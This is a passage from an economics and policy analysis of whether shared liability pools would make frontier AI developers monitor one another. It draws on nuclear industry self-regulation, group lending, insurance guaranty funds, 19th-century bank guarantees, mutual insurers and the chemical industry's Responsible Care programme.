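Pressure from INPO on the worst plants would produce this result. But the NRC also tightened its oversight after the accident, presumably with most attention to the same plants. Some of those plants may also have had bad luck before 1979 and then returned to normal. Every owner joined INPO, so the study has no American plants outside INPO for comparison, and comparing the years before and after the accident can't separate INPO's effect from the accident's other effects.

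INPO's own index of plant performance, which includes capacity factors and automatic emergency shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. Several other changes could have contributed:

- Utilities worked through the Electric Power Research Institute, which they had set up before the accident, to standardise safety guidelines and develop better inspection technology.
- The number of companies operating reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2011, so experienced operators ran more of the plants.
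- State regulators began to reward high output. From 1988, for example, California paid the owner of the Diablo Canyon plant a fixed price for its electricity, well above the variable cost.
- Wholesale electricity markets gave owners a further reason to keep reactors running, and several studies found that capacity factors rose in plants that sold into them.

Taylor and Wolak discuss these influences and still call INPO a major factor. That is plausible because INPO could affect how staff did their jobs in ways that a price incentive could not, but no study they cite isolates INPO's share of the improvement.

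The absence of another core meltdown is weak evidence of how much safer INPO made the plants. If the yearly chance of core damage across the industry was 0.5%, the chance of none in 45 years was about 80%. If the yearly chance was 2%, the chance of none was still about 40%. The clean record therefore only doubles the odds of the lower rate relative to the higher one.

Reliability and safety also sometimes conflict. Unexpected shutdowns can stress a plant, so having fewer is usually a good sign. But an owner can also raise a plant's capacity factor by postponing an inspection. Taylor and Wolak warn that selling at market prices could make this conflict worse, because prices sometimes jump to many times their normal level, and an owner might then keep running a plant that it would otherwise have shut for safety reasons.

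### Secrecy and the hole in the reactor

INPO's confidentiality makes its work hard to judge from outside. Neighbours of a plant can't find out its grade, and independent researchers can't easily test whether poor grades predict trouble. INPO shares lessons with the rest of the industry after removing the plant's name. It also meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. The NRC can therefore act on some of what INPO knows, but the public has to trust INPO and the NRC.

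A shared reputation can give owners a reason to hide problems as well as to fix them. Trout describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer after the accident. As the trial brought out embarrassing information about both companies, other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Trout offers this as an example of the industry protecting its common reputation, but it did so by keeping evidence about a serious accident from the public, which was probably not in the interest of people who lived near reactors.

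INPO's methods also failed at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone unheeded in 1977. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the reactor's lid found a cavity about the size of a football. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, had leaked through the crack for several years and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the highly pressurized water.

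INPO's evaluators would have visited the plant more than once while the cavity grew if they kept to their usual schedule. The NRC had inspectors stationed there, but neither organisation found the cavity. Other owners had discovered similar cracks in 2001, and the NRC wanted Davis-Besse to shut by the end of that year for an inspection. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, persuaded the NRC to wait until February. FirstEnergy's own investigation later blamed managers who had put production ahead of safety. The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy roughly $600 million.

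INPO circulated the lessons to other owners and published principles for a strong safety culture, so the industry handled this near miss better than the one in 1977. But Price-Anderson played no part in either case. The operators found the open valve in time in 1977 and the lining held in 2002, so the public suffered no harm, and no other owner received a bill that might have prompted it to look into Davis-Besse.

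## When does paying for others' accidents make firms monitor them?

Shared liability gives firms an incentive to monitor one another, but the incentive may be too small to act on. For reactor owners in 1979 it was worth perhaps $25,000 a year per reactor, so the nuclear record is weak evidence about a pool with much larger charges. Economists' models of the same problem in partnerships, village lending and insurance show how large the charge must be and what else a pool needs.

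### What an inspection is worth

Suppose one member of a pool of n members causes an accident, pays all it can, and leaves an excess loss, L. The other n − 1 members (its peers) split the excess equally, so each pays L/(n − 1). If monitoring this member would cut the yearly chance of the accident by Δ, it would save the peers an average of ΔL a year in total, or ΔL/(n − 1) each.

In a pool of five developers, with L at $50 billion and Δ at 0.2 percentage points, each of the four peers would owe $12.5 billion after the accident. Monitoring saves each peer an expected $25 million a year, or $100 million for all four. If an inspection costs $40 million a year, no peer will buy it alone, although the four would gain $60 million a year by buying it together.

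Any two peers could also split the cost of the inspection. Each would pay $20 million and save $25 million, while the other two would each save $25 million without paying. Each peer would therefore prefer that two others pay, so the inspection may not happen even though two buyers would be enough. The problem grows with the size of the pool, as the table shows for the same loss and inspection.

| Members | Yearly saving per peer | Peers needed to cover a $40m inspection |
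|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100m | 1 |
| 3 | $50m | 1 |
| 5 | $25m | 2 |
| 10 | $11.1m | 4 |
| 20 | $5.3m | 8 |
| 95 | $1.1m | 38 |

These savings hold only if every peer can pay its share. A peer that would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion can lose only that much, so its saving in the five-member pool falls from $25 million to $10 million.

Δ also depends on whether the developer fixes what inspectors find. Suppose a weakness in a developer's security adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it, and the developer fixes 80% of what they find. Multiplying these gives the 0.2 points in the example. If the developer fixed only 20%, Δ would fall to 0.05 points and the four peers together would save $25 million, less than the inspection costs.

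A common inspector solves part of the problem. If each of the four peers sent its own team, together they would spend $160 million to save $100 million, assuming that the later teams found nothing new. One shared team costs each peer $10 million. If that team inspects all five developers, each member pays $40 million a year and saves $100 million from the inspections of the other four. INPO is such an inspector for reactor owners. Dues must also be mandatory, because a developer that stopped paying would still benefit from the inspections the others bought.

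The economist Khalil and his co-authors find a similar pattern in a model of several financiers who back the same firm. Financiers who can coordinate their monitoring, or check how much the others are doing, monitor heavily, even excessively. Otherwise, free-riding can reduce monitoring to very low levels.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, expects a pool to lead AI developers to monitor one another. He also argues that if a pool creates moral hazard by making some members more reckless, the others will have more reason to press them to be careful. The model partly supports him. If recklessness doubled Δ to 0.4 points, a $40 million inspection would save each peer $50 million, so each would be willing to buy it alone. But the peers would have to notice the recklessness before they paid for an inspection, and a developer's riskiest decisions may be the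 hardest to see from outside.

### Why a better formula doesn't solve free-riding

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose members produce something together and can observe only their total output. He proved that, under fairly general conditions, no way of dividing the bill can make every peer do its part.

Suppose five partners split their firm's profit equally. An extra hour of work would bring the firm $100 and take effort that a partner values at $60, so the partner should do it. But the partner would receive only $20 of the $100, so he doesn't. An unequal split would strengthen the incentive for some partners only by weakening it for others. For everyone to put in the right effort, each partner would have to receive the full $100 from an extra $100 of profit, which means the firm would have to pay out $500.

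Border's (2004) lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*, which fill gaps in the proof, give the general version. Member i chooses an effort that costs vᵢ, and the team produces output x. Effort is efficient when the last unit adds as much to x as to vᵢ. A member paid a share sᵢ(x) stops when the last unit adds as much to sᵢ as to vᵢ. Both conditions hold only if sᵢ rises by a dollar whenever x does. But the shares always add up to x, so with two or more members they can't all rise by a dollar when x rises by one. Border shows that the result also holds for payment rules with sudden jumps.

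The solution is to let total payments differ from the output. In Border's example, each member gets a fixed sum if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short, and no one on the team keeps the leftover money. Holmström argued that this makes an outsider useful, because someone has to administer a scheme that the members would rather renegotiate. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that this solution doesn't generally work when members dislike risk.

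The equivalent for a liability pool would be to charge each of the four peers the full $50 billion after an accident, for a total of $200 billion for $50 billion of harm. The inspection would then save each peer $100 million a year, so each would be willing to pay for it alone. But few companies could pay that much after an accident, and all five members would have a strong reason to conceal one or dispute its cause.

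Holmström's result matters less for the developer that causes the accident, because courts can usually identify that firm and make it pay first. They can't tell from the accident which of its four peers neglected to monitor it, so the free-riding the theorem describes is among the monitors. A common inspector also reduces this free-riding, because anyone can see whether a member has paid its dues.

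### Two farmers and a loan

*Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets* (Stiglitz, 1990) explains how shared liability can still improve conduct. Its main case is the Grameen Bank of Bangladesh, which made loans averaging about $70 to groups of roughly five borrowers who were responsible for one another's debts. Nobody in the group could borrow again until the group had repaid.

His borrowers resemble judgment-proof developers because they keep the profit when a project succeeds and pay nothing when it fails. In a simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, a farmer borrows $100 and can plant one of two crops. The safe crop succeeds 90% of the time and brings in $150 when it does. The risky crop succeeds 60% of the time and brings in $172. The safe crop is better on average, bringing in $135 against about $103.

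A lender that expects the farmer to plant the safe crop must ask for $111 back to break even. On those terms the farmer expects to make $35.00 from the safe crop and $36.50 from the risky one, because the lender bears more of the risky crop's losses. So the farmer plants the risky crop, and a lender that foresees this refuses the loan.

Now suppose two neighbours cosign each other's loans. If one farmer's crop fails and the other's succeeds, the successful farmer pays the lender an extra $20, which lets the lender reduce the basic repayment to $109. Each farmer still expects to make $35.00 if both plant the safe crop, but only $32.90 if both plant the risky one, so as a pair they now prefer the safe crop.

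But either farmer could still gain by cheating. If one plants the risky crop while the other plants the safe one, the cheat expects $36.50 and the honest neighbour only $29.60. Shared liability does not change the cheat's incentive, but it gives the neighbour a reason to stop him, since the neighbour expects to lose $5.40 if he cheats. Stiglitz assumes that the neighbour can stop him. In his model the two see each other's fields at no cost and decide together what to plant, and if one cheats, the lender can declare the loan in default and take all the proceeds.

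Under those assumptions, a small amount of cosigning makes borrowers better off. They bear more risk, but a lower interest rate compensates them for it, and the lender can safely offer a larger loan. Stiglitz calls the paper a first attempt at a theory, and it covers only two borrowers. Most of the difficulty in applying it to a pool of developers lies in its assumptions.

### Four conditions

Taken together, these models and their successors suggest that shared liability works when members

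- can observe one another's conduct,
- can punish carelessness,
- are few, and
- cannot profit by colluding against whoever bears the rest of the loss.

The first condition determines whether mutual support does good or harm. Suppose a car insurer makes a driver pay the first $1,000 of any claim, to give him a reason to drive carefully, and his brother promises to refund it. The promise removes that incentive if the brother never sees him drive, but a brother who sits beside him on every journey can insist on careful driving in return. Arnott and Stiglitz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Nonmarket Institutions*, conclude more generally that help among family and friends is harmful when the helpers know no more than the insurer, and beneficial when they can observe one another's care perfectly.

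Varian (1989), in *Monitoring Agents with Other Agents*, gets a similar result for employers and lenders. An employer or lender loses when its workers or borrowers insure one another against outcomes it can also see, and gains when they can cover misfortunes it can't see.

A pool whose members couldn't see into one another's laboratories would thus spread losses without improving care. If the responsible developer must first pay everything it can, its peers' contributions don't weaken its incentive to be careful. If the peers start paying earlier, they reduce that incentive and can't make up for it by monitoring the developer.

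The second condition is hard to meet because a penalty has to hurt the careless member more than carelessness benefits it. Besley and Coate (1995), in *Group Lending, Repayment Incentives and Social Collateral*, analyse repayment as a game between jointly liable borrowers and find that joint liability can raise or lower repayment. Suppose two borrowers owe $100 each and one can't pay. The other may cover both debts to keep the group's credit. But if defaulting would cost him the equivalent of $150, he would repay $100 if he were liable only for his own loan, but would default rather than pay $200 for both. Joint liability then loses the lender $100. A developer facing a charge larger than the value of staying in business would have the same choice.

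Joint liability does better in this model when members can threaten each other with sufficiently severe social penalties, according to *Group Lending Under Dynamic Incentives as a Borrower Discipline Device* (2000). Villagers can shun a neighbour who has let them down. Developers have fewer social ties, so a pool would probably have to write its penalties into a contract, as Stiglitz's lender does.

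Peers can also help a careless member improve. In a standard model of an employer and a worker, Varian shows that the employer gains more from a monitor who lowers the cost of the right action by a dollar than from one who raises the cost of the wrong action by a dollar. Both make the right action relatively more attractive, but the first also makes the job more attractive, so the employer can pay less to fill it. In the first section's example, the other four developers could cover the $200 million a year that kept the risky one from adopting the safety measure and still be much better off. But developers might then hold back on safety in the hope that their rivals would pay for it. Friedman expects a pool to encourage members to share tools that work for everyone, which gives them less reason to hold back.

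On the third condition, Stiglitz gives two reasons why large groups monitor badly. Each member hopes that somebody else will do the work and bear the ill will of reporting a neighbour, and each loses so little from one default that monitoring is hardly worth the trouble. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, likewise find that small teams can write more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer sees only their joint output. But members of small groups each bear more risk. In a pool of three developers, each of the other two would owe $25 billion of the $50 billion loss, twice what each peer would owe in a pool of five.

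Small groups also make the fourth condition harder to meet, because a few members can more easily agree to keep quiet. Stiglitz's two farmers act as a team, so if both did choose the risky crop, neither would tell the lender. If one reported the other, the other could report him in return. Two developers that inspected each other could reach a similar understanding, which would harm the people who bear losses above the pool's limit.

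In Varian's model of group lending, sound borrowers reject a bribe to admit a bad one only when an honest project at least doubles the money invested. The bank interviews one member of a group at random and lends to everyone if that member is sound. For example, five sound borrowers, each seeking $100, must decide whether to admit a sixth who will never repay but offers each of them $20 out of his own loan. Admitting him creates a one-in-six chance that the bank interviews him and refuses them all. If their projects would each earn $80 after repayment, they accept, because a five-in-six chance of making $100 is worth $83 on average. If their projects would each earn $120, they turn him away, because accepting would bring an average of only $117.

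Among AI developers, the bribe might be cheap computing power or a favourable licence in return for a lenient report. Varian's result suggests that members resist such offers when they could lose a lot if an outsider looked closely. A regulator could create that risk by occasionally checking the pool's own inspections.

Stiglitz adds that when borrowers choose their own groups, the safest pair up with one another, leaving the riskiest to form a group together. This spares safe borrowers from subsidising risky ones. In a voluntary AI pool, cautious developers would likewise exclude the reckless ones, whose victims would most need compensation.

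### When the members are rivals

Frontier developers compete for customers, staff and investors, so a developer can gain from a rival's accident even if it has to help pay for it. Two farmers in the same village hardly compete, because neither one's harvest affects the price of rice.

When a rival has a catastrophe, a peer gains b, for example from customers who switch to it, and loses r through public distrust and tighter regulation. The yearly value of monitoring to that peer becomes Δ × (L/(n − 1) + r − b). In the five-member example, the peer's charge is $12.5 billion. If it would gain $15 billion and lose nothing from distrust or regulation, monitoring is worth minus $5 million a year to it, so it wouldn't want the monitoring even for free. If new regulation also cost it $10 billion, the value would be $15 million a year.

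These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Customers might leave AI products altogether after a catastrophe, which would put b close to zero. But the formula shows that a pool doesn't automatically give rivals a reason to protect one another. Friedman argues that tying developers' finances together would counteract the race between them. That depends on whether the charge, plus the damage to the industry's reputation, exceeds what a developer could gain from a rival's failure.

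Rivalry can also produce too much monitoring of the wrong kind. Suppose an inspection could delay a competitor's new model by a month, and the delay was worth $60 million to each of the other developers. Any one of them would pay the full $40 million for an inspection, even if it did nothing for safety. Free-riding would disappear, but developers would inspect their strongest competitors rather than the most dangerous ones. The inspected developer would suspect this motive and reveal as little as possible.

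A common inspector with its own staff reduces this danger, provided that the members can't control what it inspects. Trout recommends a similar arrangement for different reasons. He wants policymakers to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major developers against catastrophe. Because it would bear all of their insured losses, it would keep the full benefit of its inspections, and no other insurer could free-ride on its work.

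### What happened when a bank dropped joint liability

Peer monitoring may not explain the Grameen Bank's high repayment rate. Varian reports that Grameen recovered 98% of its loans, against 30 to 40% for conventional lenders in Bangladesh. But unlike those lenders, Grameen chose different clients, made smaller loans, kept groups together for years and cut off credit to groups that failed to repay. Any of these differences might explain the gap.

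Later practice also raises doubts. According to Armendariz and Morduch's *Microfinance Beyond Group Lending*, Grameen and the Bolivian lender BancoSol both stopped using group lending for their wealthier and best-established borrowers, whom group programmes had tended to restrict.

The best test is a pair of randomised trials by Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan, published in 2014 as *Group versus Individual Liability*. They worked with a bank in the Philippines that lent to women in centres of about 20 members. In the first trial, the bank released members of a randomly chosen half of 169 existing centres from liability for one another's loans. Members still attended weekly meetings. After three years, default was no higher in the centres without joint liability, and those centres had grown larger. In the second trial, the researchers randomly assigned new areas to group or individual liability.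 After two years, default rates again didn't differ, although the bank's staff set up fewer centres in the areas with individual liability.

If joint liability had been holding down default, removing it should have raised default. One possible reason it didn't is that the meetings were much of what kept default down. Members still repaid in front of their neighbours and may still have helped one another. This fits the theory in de Quidt, Fetzer and Ghatak (2016), in which individual liability is preferable when borrowers have weak social ties, explicit joint liability is better when ties are of middling strength, and individual liability can be better again when ties are strong, because members then support one another without a contract.

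*Using Repayment Data to Test Across Models of Joint Liability Lending* finds in survey data that borrowing groups repaid better where the whole village was more likely to refuse credit to a defaulter, and worse where members shared more with one another. These correlations could reflect other differences between villages, but they suggest that penalties matter and fit the concern that friendly groups go easy on their members.

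The trials are only indirect evidence about AI developers, because the loans were small, the borrowers knew one another, and the bank already had a working system of meetings. Still, the trials suggest that regular contact and exposure to peers can sustain good conduct without shared liability, much as INPO's private meetings of chief executives did among reactor owners.

### What insurers did when they had to pay for one another

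American insurers are more like AI developers than village borrowers are, because they are companies that compete with one another and understand one another's business. Every state has a guaranty fund, which charges surviving insurers to pay the policyholders of one that fails. Friedman models his AI proposal on these funds.

*Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, a 1997 study by Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith, found that property and liability insurers' investments became riskier after states passed guaranty laws. States passed these laws at different times, which allowed the researchers to compare insurers' conduct before and after. If the shared charges had led insurers to monitor one another effectively, their investments should have become safer.

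The increase came mainly from stock insurers, which outside shareholders own, rather than from mutuals. This is consistent with their owners' incentives. When a stock insurer's risky investment succeeds, its shareholders keep the profit, and when the investment fails badly, the guaranty fund pays most of the claims. A mutual's owners are also its policyholders, so they have much less to gain by putting their own cover at risk. Frontier developers mostly resemble stock insurers. Even if they formed a mutual to insure themselves, outside shareholders would still own most of the developers and profit from risk.

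This is serious evidence against the hopeful prediction, because it comes from a real industry whose firms share charges. It has two limits as a guide to AI. First, a guaranty fund removes a check on insurers. Policyholders who know the fund will pay them have less reason to avoid a shaky insurer, so the insurer can take more risk without losing business. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers to the developer, so they would have had no business to withdraw in the first place.

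Second, a state's guaranty fund spreads its charges over many insurers, so each has little to gain from monitoring any other. The state also supervises insurers' finances, which gives them another reason not to monitor each other. Five developers in a pool, each facing charges of $12.5 billion, would have a far stronger motive. But insurers publish detailed financial accounts that their rivals know how to read, an advantage an AI pool would lack.

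## How well have other industries policed their own members?

Insurers took more risk after American states made them pay for one another's failures. More than a century earlier, a group of Indiana banks with a similar obligation went 23 years without a failure. The group could also inspect its members and close careless ones.

### Banks that guaranteed one another's debts

In the 1830s Americans mostly paid with notes that banks issued and promised to redeem in gold or silver coin. When a bank failed, people holding its notes could lose their money. Many had not chosen the bank, because workers had to take whatever notes their employers paid them in. That makes noteholders a closer parallel to the victims of an AI accident than the policyholders whom guaranty funds protect.

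Six states tried to protect these creditors. New York, Vermont and Michigan set up insurance funds. A New York bank paid 0.5% of its capital into the fund each year until it had contributed 3%, and the state used the money to repay the creditors of failed banks. Indiana, Ohio and Iowa used mutual guarantees, under which the surviving banks had to pay a failed bank's debts themselves. These states called each member a branch of the "State Bank", but each was an independent bank with its own shareholders and profits.

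New York's fund ran out of money. Four member banks failed in 1841 with claims of more than $1.7 million, when the fund had $572,000 available, and three more failed the next year. The state borrowed nearly $1 million to pay the creditors, some of whom waited until 1847. *An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement, 2010) reports a finding by Warren Weber of the Minneapolis Fed that noteholders who couldn't wait commonly gave up 30% to 50% of their notes' face value. In Michigan, all but one of the fund's member banks closed within three years, and their creditors got nothing from the fund.

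None of Indiana's branches failed between 1834 and 1857. One got into serious difficulty, and the others seem to have lent it money to keep it open. In Ohio, ten branches got into trouble. The scheme rescued six, and the surviving branches redeemed the notes of the other four in full. Depositors at those four may have lost money, because Ohio's guarantee covered only notes. These figures come from Golembe and Warburton's *Insurance of Bank Obligations in Six States During the Period 1829-1866* (1958), a history written for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

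Calomiris (1990), in *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?*, argues that self-regulation worked because mutual liability made it credible. The banks that would pay for a failure also had the power to prevent it. In Indiana, the board that supervised all the branches included one director from each, along with a president and four directors whom the legislature appointed. The board examined each branch two or three times a year and could restrict its lending and dividends. The law required the board to close any branch whose mismanagement endangered the others.

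New York had three commissioners for about 90 banks. They could ask a court to close a bank only if it was insolvent or had broken the law, so they could do little about one that was merely reckless. The law also barred them from owning bank shares, which kept them impartial but meant they lost nothing when a bank failed. The member banks chose two of the three commissioners until 1837, when the governor began appointing all three.

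Indiana's legislature required the examinations, so its case isn't evidence that shared liability leads members to inspect one another voluntarily. Ohio and Iowa are better tests because their laws left examinations to the boards, on which the branches held most of the seats. Both boards chose to examine every branch, once a year in Ohio and twice a year in Iowa, although they had Indiana's example to copy.

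### Why Indiana did better than Ohio

Weber thinks Indiana did better than Ohio because its branches had more to lose. He estimated that if an average branch failed, each of the others would have had to pay about 20% of its capital in Indiana but only about 5% in Ohio. Indiana's guarantee covered all of a branch's debts, and Indiana had 13 branches, while Ohio had about 33.

The number of branches seems to have mattered more. Weber's percentages imply that a failure would have cost the other branches a total of about 2.4 times one branch's capital in Indiana (12 × 20%) and 1.6 times in Ohio (32 × 5%). Indiana's total was about 1.5 times as large, but Ohio divided its total among 2.7 times as many branches. In the previous section's pool of five AI developers, each peer owed $12.5 billion, which would be about 20% of capital, as in Indiana, for a developer with about $60 billion.

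There are several reasons to be careful with this evidence:

- Ohio and Iowa started their schemes after financial crises had passed, while Michigan started just before the panic of 1837. Timing can't explain Indiana's record, though, because its scheme began in 1834 and went through the same panic.
- Weber found that member banks in the other states, including Ohio, failed about as often as comparable banks outside the schemes, or somewhat more often. Ohio's guarantee protected noteholders well, but it doesn't seem to have made the branches safer than their uninsured counterparts.
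- The branches were the only banks in Indiana until the early 1850s, so they probably competed with one another much less than AI developers do.
- Hartley, an economist at Mount Holyoke College, disputes that the guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa were a success at all.

Hartley's doubt seems strongest for Ohio and Iowa. Indiana's record is hard to dismiss, since Golembe and Warburton counted 70 cases of serious bank difficulty in the state and 69 were at banks outside the scheme. They find it hard to credit anything but the quality of the supervision. Still, this is one group of 13 banks, and the supervision and the high stakes came together, so we can't tell how well either would have worked alone.

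### Mills that insured one another

The New England factory mutuals are probably the best-known example of an industry that inspected its members to prevent losses. In 1835, fire insurance rates were rising for all mill owners, regardless of their fire records, according to the business-history library Hagley. Zachariah Allen, who owned a woollen mill in Providence, Rhode Island, had installed fire protection and asked his insurer for a lower premium, but the insurer refused.

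Allen and several other mill owners responded by founding the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company. It accepted only well-maintained factories of "the finest construction", in the words of Small State Big History, a Rhode Island history site. It inspected every factory once a year, according to Insurance Hall of Fame's *Zachariah Allen*. Company executives did the first inspections. As membership grew, the company hired engineers solely to inspect factories, according to *Zachariah Allen (1795-1882)*, an account of his work. At the end of each policy term, the company returned unspent premiums to its members.

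Members paid for inspections through their premiums, which avoided much of the free-riding described in the previous section. The mutual also used several of the tools Trout lists for containing moral hazard. It monitored members, refused bad risks, and left members with part of the cost of every fire, because losses reduced their refunds.

The insurer FM, the mutuals' successor, claims in *Our history* that inspections and proper fire prevention led to "dramatically fewer losses". FM gives no figures and has an obvious interest in making the claim. Even a large fall in losses per mill wouldn't prove that the mutuals prevented fires, because they chose which mills to insure.

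Suppose that 50 well-kept mills each have a 1% chance of burning down in a year, and 50 careless ones each have a 4% chance. An insurer that charges every mill the same rate must collect 2.5% of the value it insures. If the well-kept mills leave to form a mutual, the mutual needs to collect only 1%, while the insurer has to charge the careless mills 4%. The mutual's members pay 60% less for insurance, but just as many mills burn down as before.

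Selection probably explains most of the founders' initial savings, since they had already installed fire protection. It explains later gains less easily, because the mutuals promoted automatic sprinklers after their introduction in 1874 and opened laboratories in 1886 to test fire-protection equipment, both of which could make a mill safer after it had joined. Cheap insurance also gave owners outside the mutuals a reason to improve their mills enough to qualify.

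The comparison with AI has a more basic weakness. The factory mutuals covered members' own property, as NEIL does for reactor owners, so a mill owner had a good reason to listen to an inspector even if he cared nothing for the other members. A developer whose model harms only strangers may lack that reason.

### How shipowners share claims

Shipowners' mutuals, known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, are closer to the proposed AI pools because they cover harm to others, such as injuries and pollution. Twelve clubs belong to an international group that insures about 90% of the world's oceangoing tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025). The clubs' members compete for cargo worldwide.

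Shipowners pay premiums known as calls, and a club can ask for more if claims are higher than expected. A member that leaves can settle its share of any unfinished years by paying a release call. West P&I, one of the clubs, has set this at 15% of its estimated total call for 2026/27. A shipowner therefore can't avoid its share of a bad year's claims by leaving just before the club asks for more money. A voluntary AI pool would also have to prevent members from doing this.

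The clubs share large claims with one another in layers. For 2026/27, the UK P&I Club lists these:

- The shipowner's own club pays the first $10 million of a claim.
- The twelve clubs share the next $90 million.
- Reinsurance covers the next $2.25 billion.
- The clubs have jointly bought a further $1 billion of cover above that.

If a claim exceeds all four layers, the clubs can make an overspill call on their members, according to the London P&I Club. Shipowners would pay $650 million of a $4 billion claim this way.

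Each club pays the first $10 million of any member's claim before the other clubs contribute, so it has a reason to be selective about whom it insures. The clubs have ships surveyed, especially older ones, and can refuse to cover an owner who neglects repairs. But governments and other bodies inspect ships too, so it is hard to tell how much the clubs' surveys achieve.

Wells (2025) reports in *IG P&I tweaks GXL structure for 2026/27 as pool claims activity shifts* that claims on the shared layer were fairly low in 2022/23 and 2023/24, then rose towards the levels of 2019–2021. A few large accidents can determine a year's total, so these changes reveal little about the condition of members' ships.

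The clubs show that competitors can share liability to outsiders for years, but they share only part of the largest claims. The layer the twelve clubs pool among themselves is less than 3% of the $3.35 billion available before an overspill call. They also keep part of the higher layers through Hydra, a reinsurer they own, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs. Commercial reinsurers take much of the rest, presumably because ships have accidents often enough for them to estimate the risk. AI developers can't buy cover on anything like that scale, so their pool would have to bear far more of the losses from a catastrophe itself.

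### Chemical companies without inspectors

When American chemical companies began to regulate themselves, they shared a bad reputation but no liability. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded by creating Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all members had to adopt.

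Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did in the programme's first decade.

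King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, worked. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Companies that joined tended to pollute more than others of similar size in the same line of business. In one statistical model, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a second, which compares each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Emissions across the whole industry nearly halved over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported large reductions that the programme did not cause.

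Because joining was voluntary, members and non-members are difficult to compare. A company might join because it expected trouble cutting pollution, and it would then look worse than non-members even if the programme had helped it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, add that few companies joined or left during the period, so the second model might have missed a real effect.

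To get around this, they used conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. If Dow faces strong local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure shouldn't directly change how much its plant in Louisiana pollutes. Their study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction in pollution per employee from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar non-members. That would cancel out more than a year of progress at the average plant, which cut its pollution by about 6% a year.

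King and Lenox suggest that membership might even do harm, because outsiders can't easily tell members apart and the programme's good reputation can protect a careless company. After an accident, the company can also point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

These studies measure routine pollution, but a liability pool would deal more with rare disasters. King and Lenox considered accidents too rare to be a useful measure. The studies also cover only about the first 12 years of the programme, before it introduced outside certification in 2002. They are still fairly strong evidence that a shared reputation alone doesn't make companies improve.

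### Which features made the difference?

The table compares the schemes on the same points. It lists Indiana and New York separately because their designs and results were so different.

| Scheme | What members shared | Who inspected | Strongest sanction | Members | What happened to losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana's State Bank | All debts of a failed branch | Board with a director from each branch | Closure | 13 | No failures |
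| New York's fund | Capped payments into a fund | Three commissioners | Court order, only for insolvency or illegality | About 90 | Fund ran out; creditors waited years |
| Factory mutuals | Fire damage to members' mills | Executives, later engineers | Refusal of cover | A few mills at first | Fewer by the insurer's account; partly selection |
| P&I clubs | Harm to others | Surveyors | Refusal of cover | 12 clubs | No clear trend |
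| Responsible Care | Reputation | Members assessed themselves | Expulsion, never used | About 180 | No faster improvement than non-members |

Effective inspection and a credible sanction seem to matter most. Indiana's board and the factory mutuals had both, and so did reactor owners once INPO could call on the regulator. New York's commissioners could inspect banks but couldn't stop them from taking reckless risks that were legal. Responsible Care formally had a sanction, but the association relied on members' own reports, so it was unlikely to learn which members deserved it.

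Large shared liability may help an industry police its members, but it doesn't seem to be essential. Nuclear reactor owners inspected one another when their shared liability was tiny. The clearest evidence that the amount of liability matters is the difference between Indiana and Ohio, a comparison of only two states.

None of these schemes shows what happens when members face a large bill but have no power over one another. A liability law for AI developers could create that situation if it only divided the cost of an accident among them. Indiana's legislature put the guarantee and the power to close a branch in the same law. Private companies would find it harder to give themselves such a power, partly because antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can impose on one another, as King and Lenox point out.

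## What pools have been proposed for frontier AI?

Indiana's law made its banks pay for one another's failures and gave them a board that could prevent those failures. Most of the proposals for frontier AI include only one of these. Ben Gil Friedman, who published his proposal while a law student, would make developers pay for one another's catastrophes and leave them to work out how to prevent such events. Cristian Trout would make developers buy insurance from a specialised insurer with the power to inspect them, but the insurance would cover much smaller losses. Nicholas Stetler and the think tank CSIS would have the federal government back up the industry by paying for the largest losses.

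### Friedman: rivals pay what the responsible developer can't

Under Friedman's scheme, which he calls shared residual liability, a statute would require all the other frontier developers to cover the damages that the developer responsible for the harm can't pay. No developer would pay anything in advance.

In the first section's example, the other four developers split the unpaid $80 billion equally. Friedman instead wants each share to reflect how risky the developer is, much as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation charges American banks more if their finances look weaker. He suggests a formula that uses computing power, the number of parameters (values learned in training) in a developer's models, and revenue from AI products.

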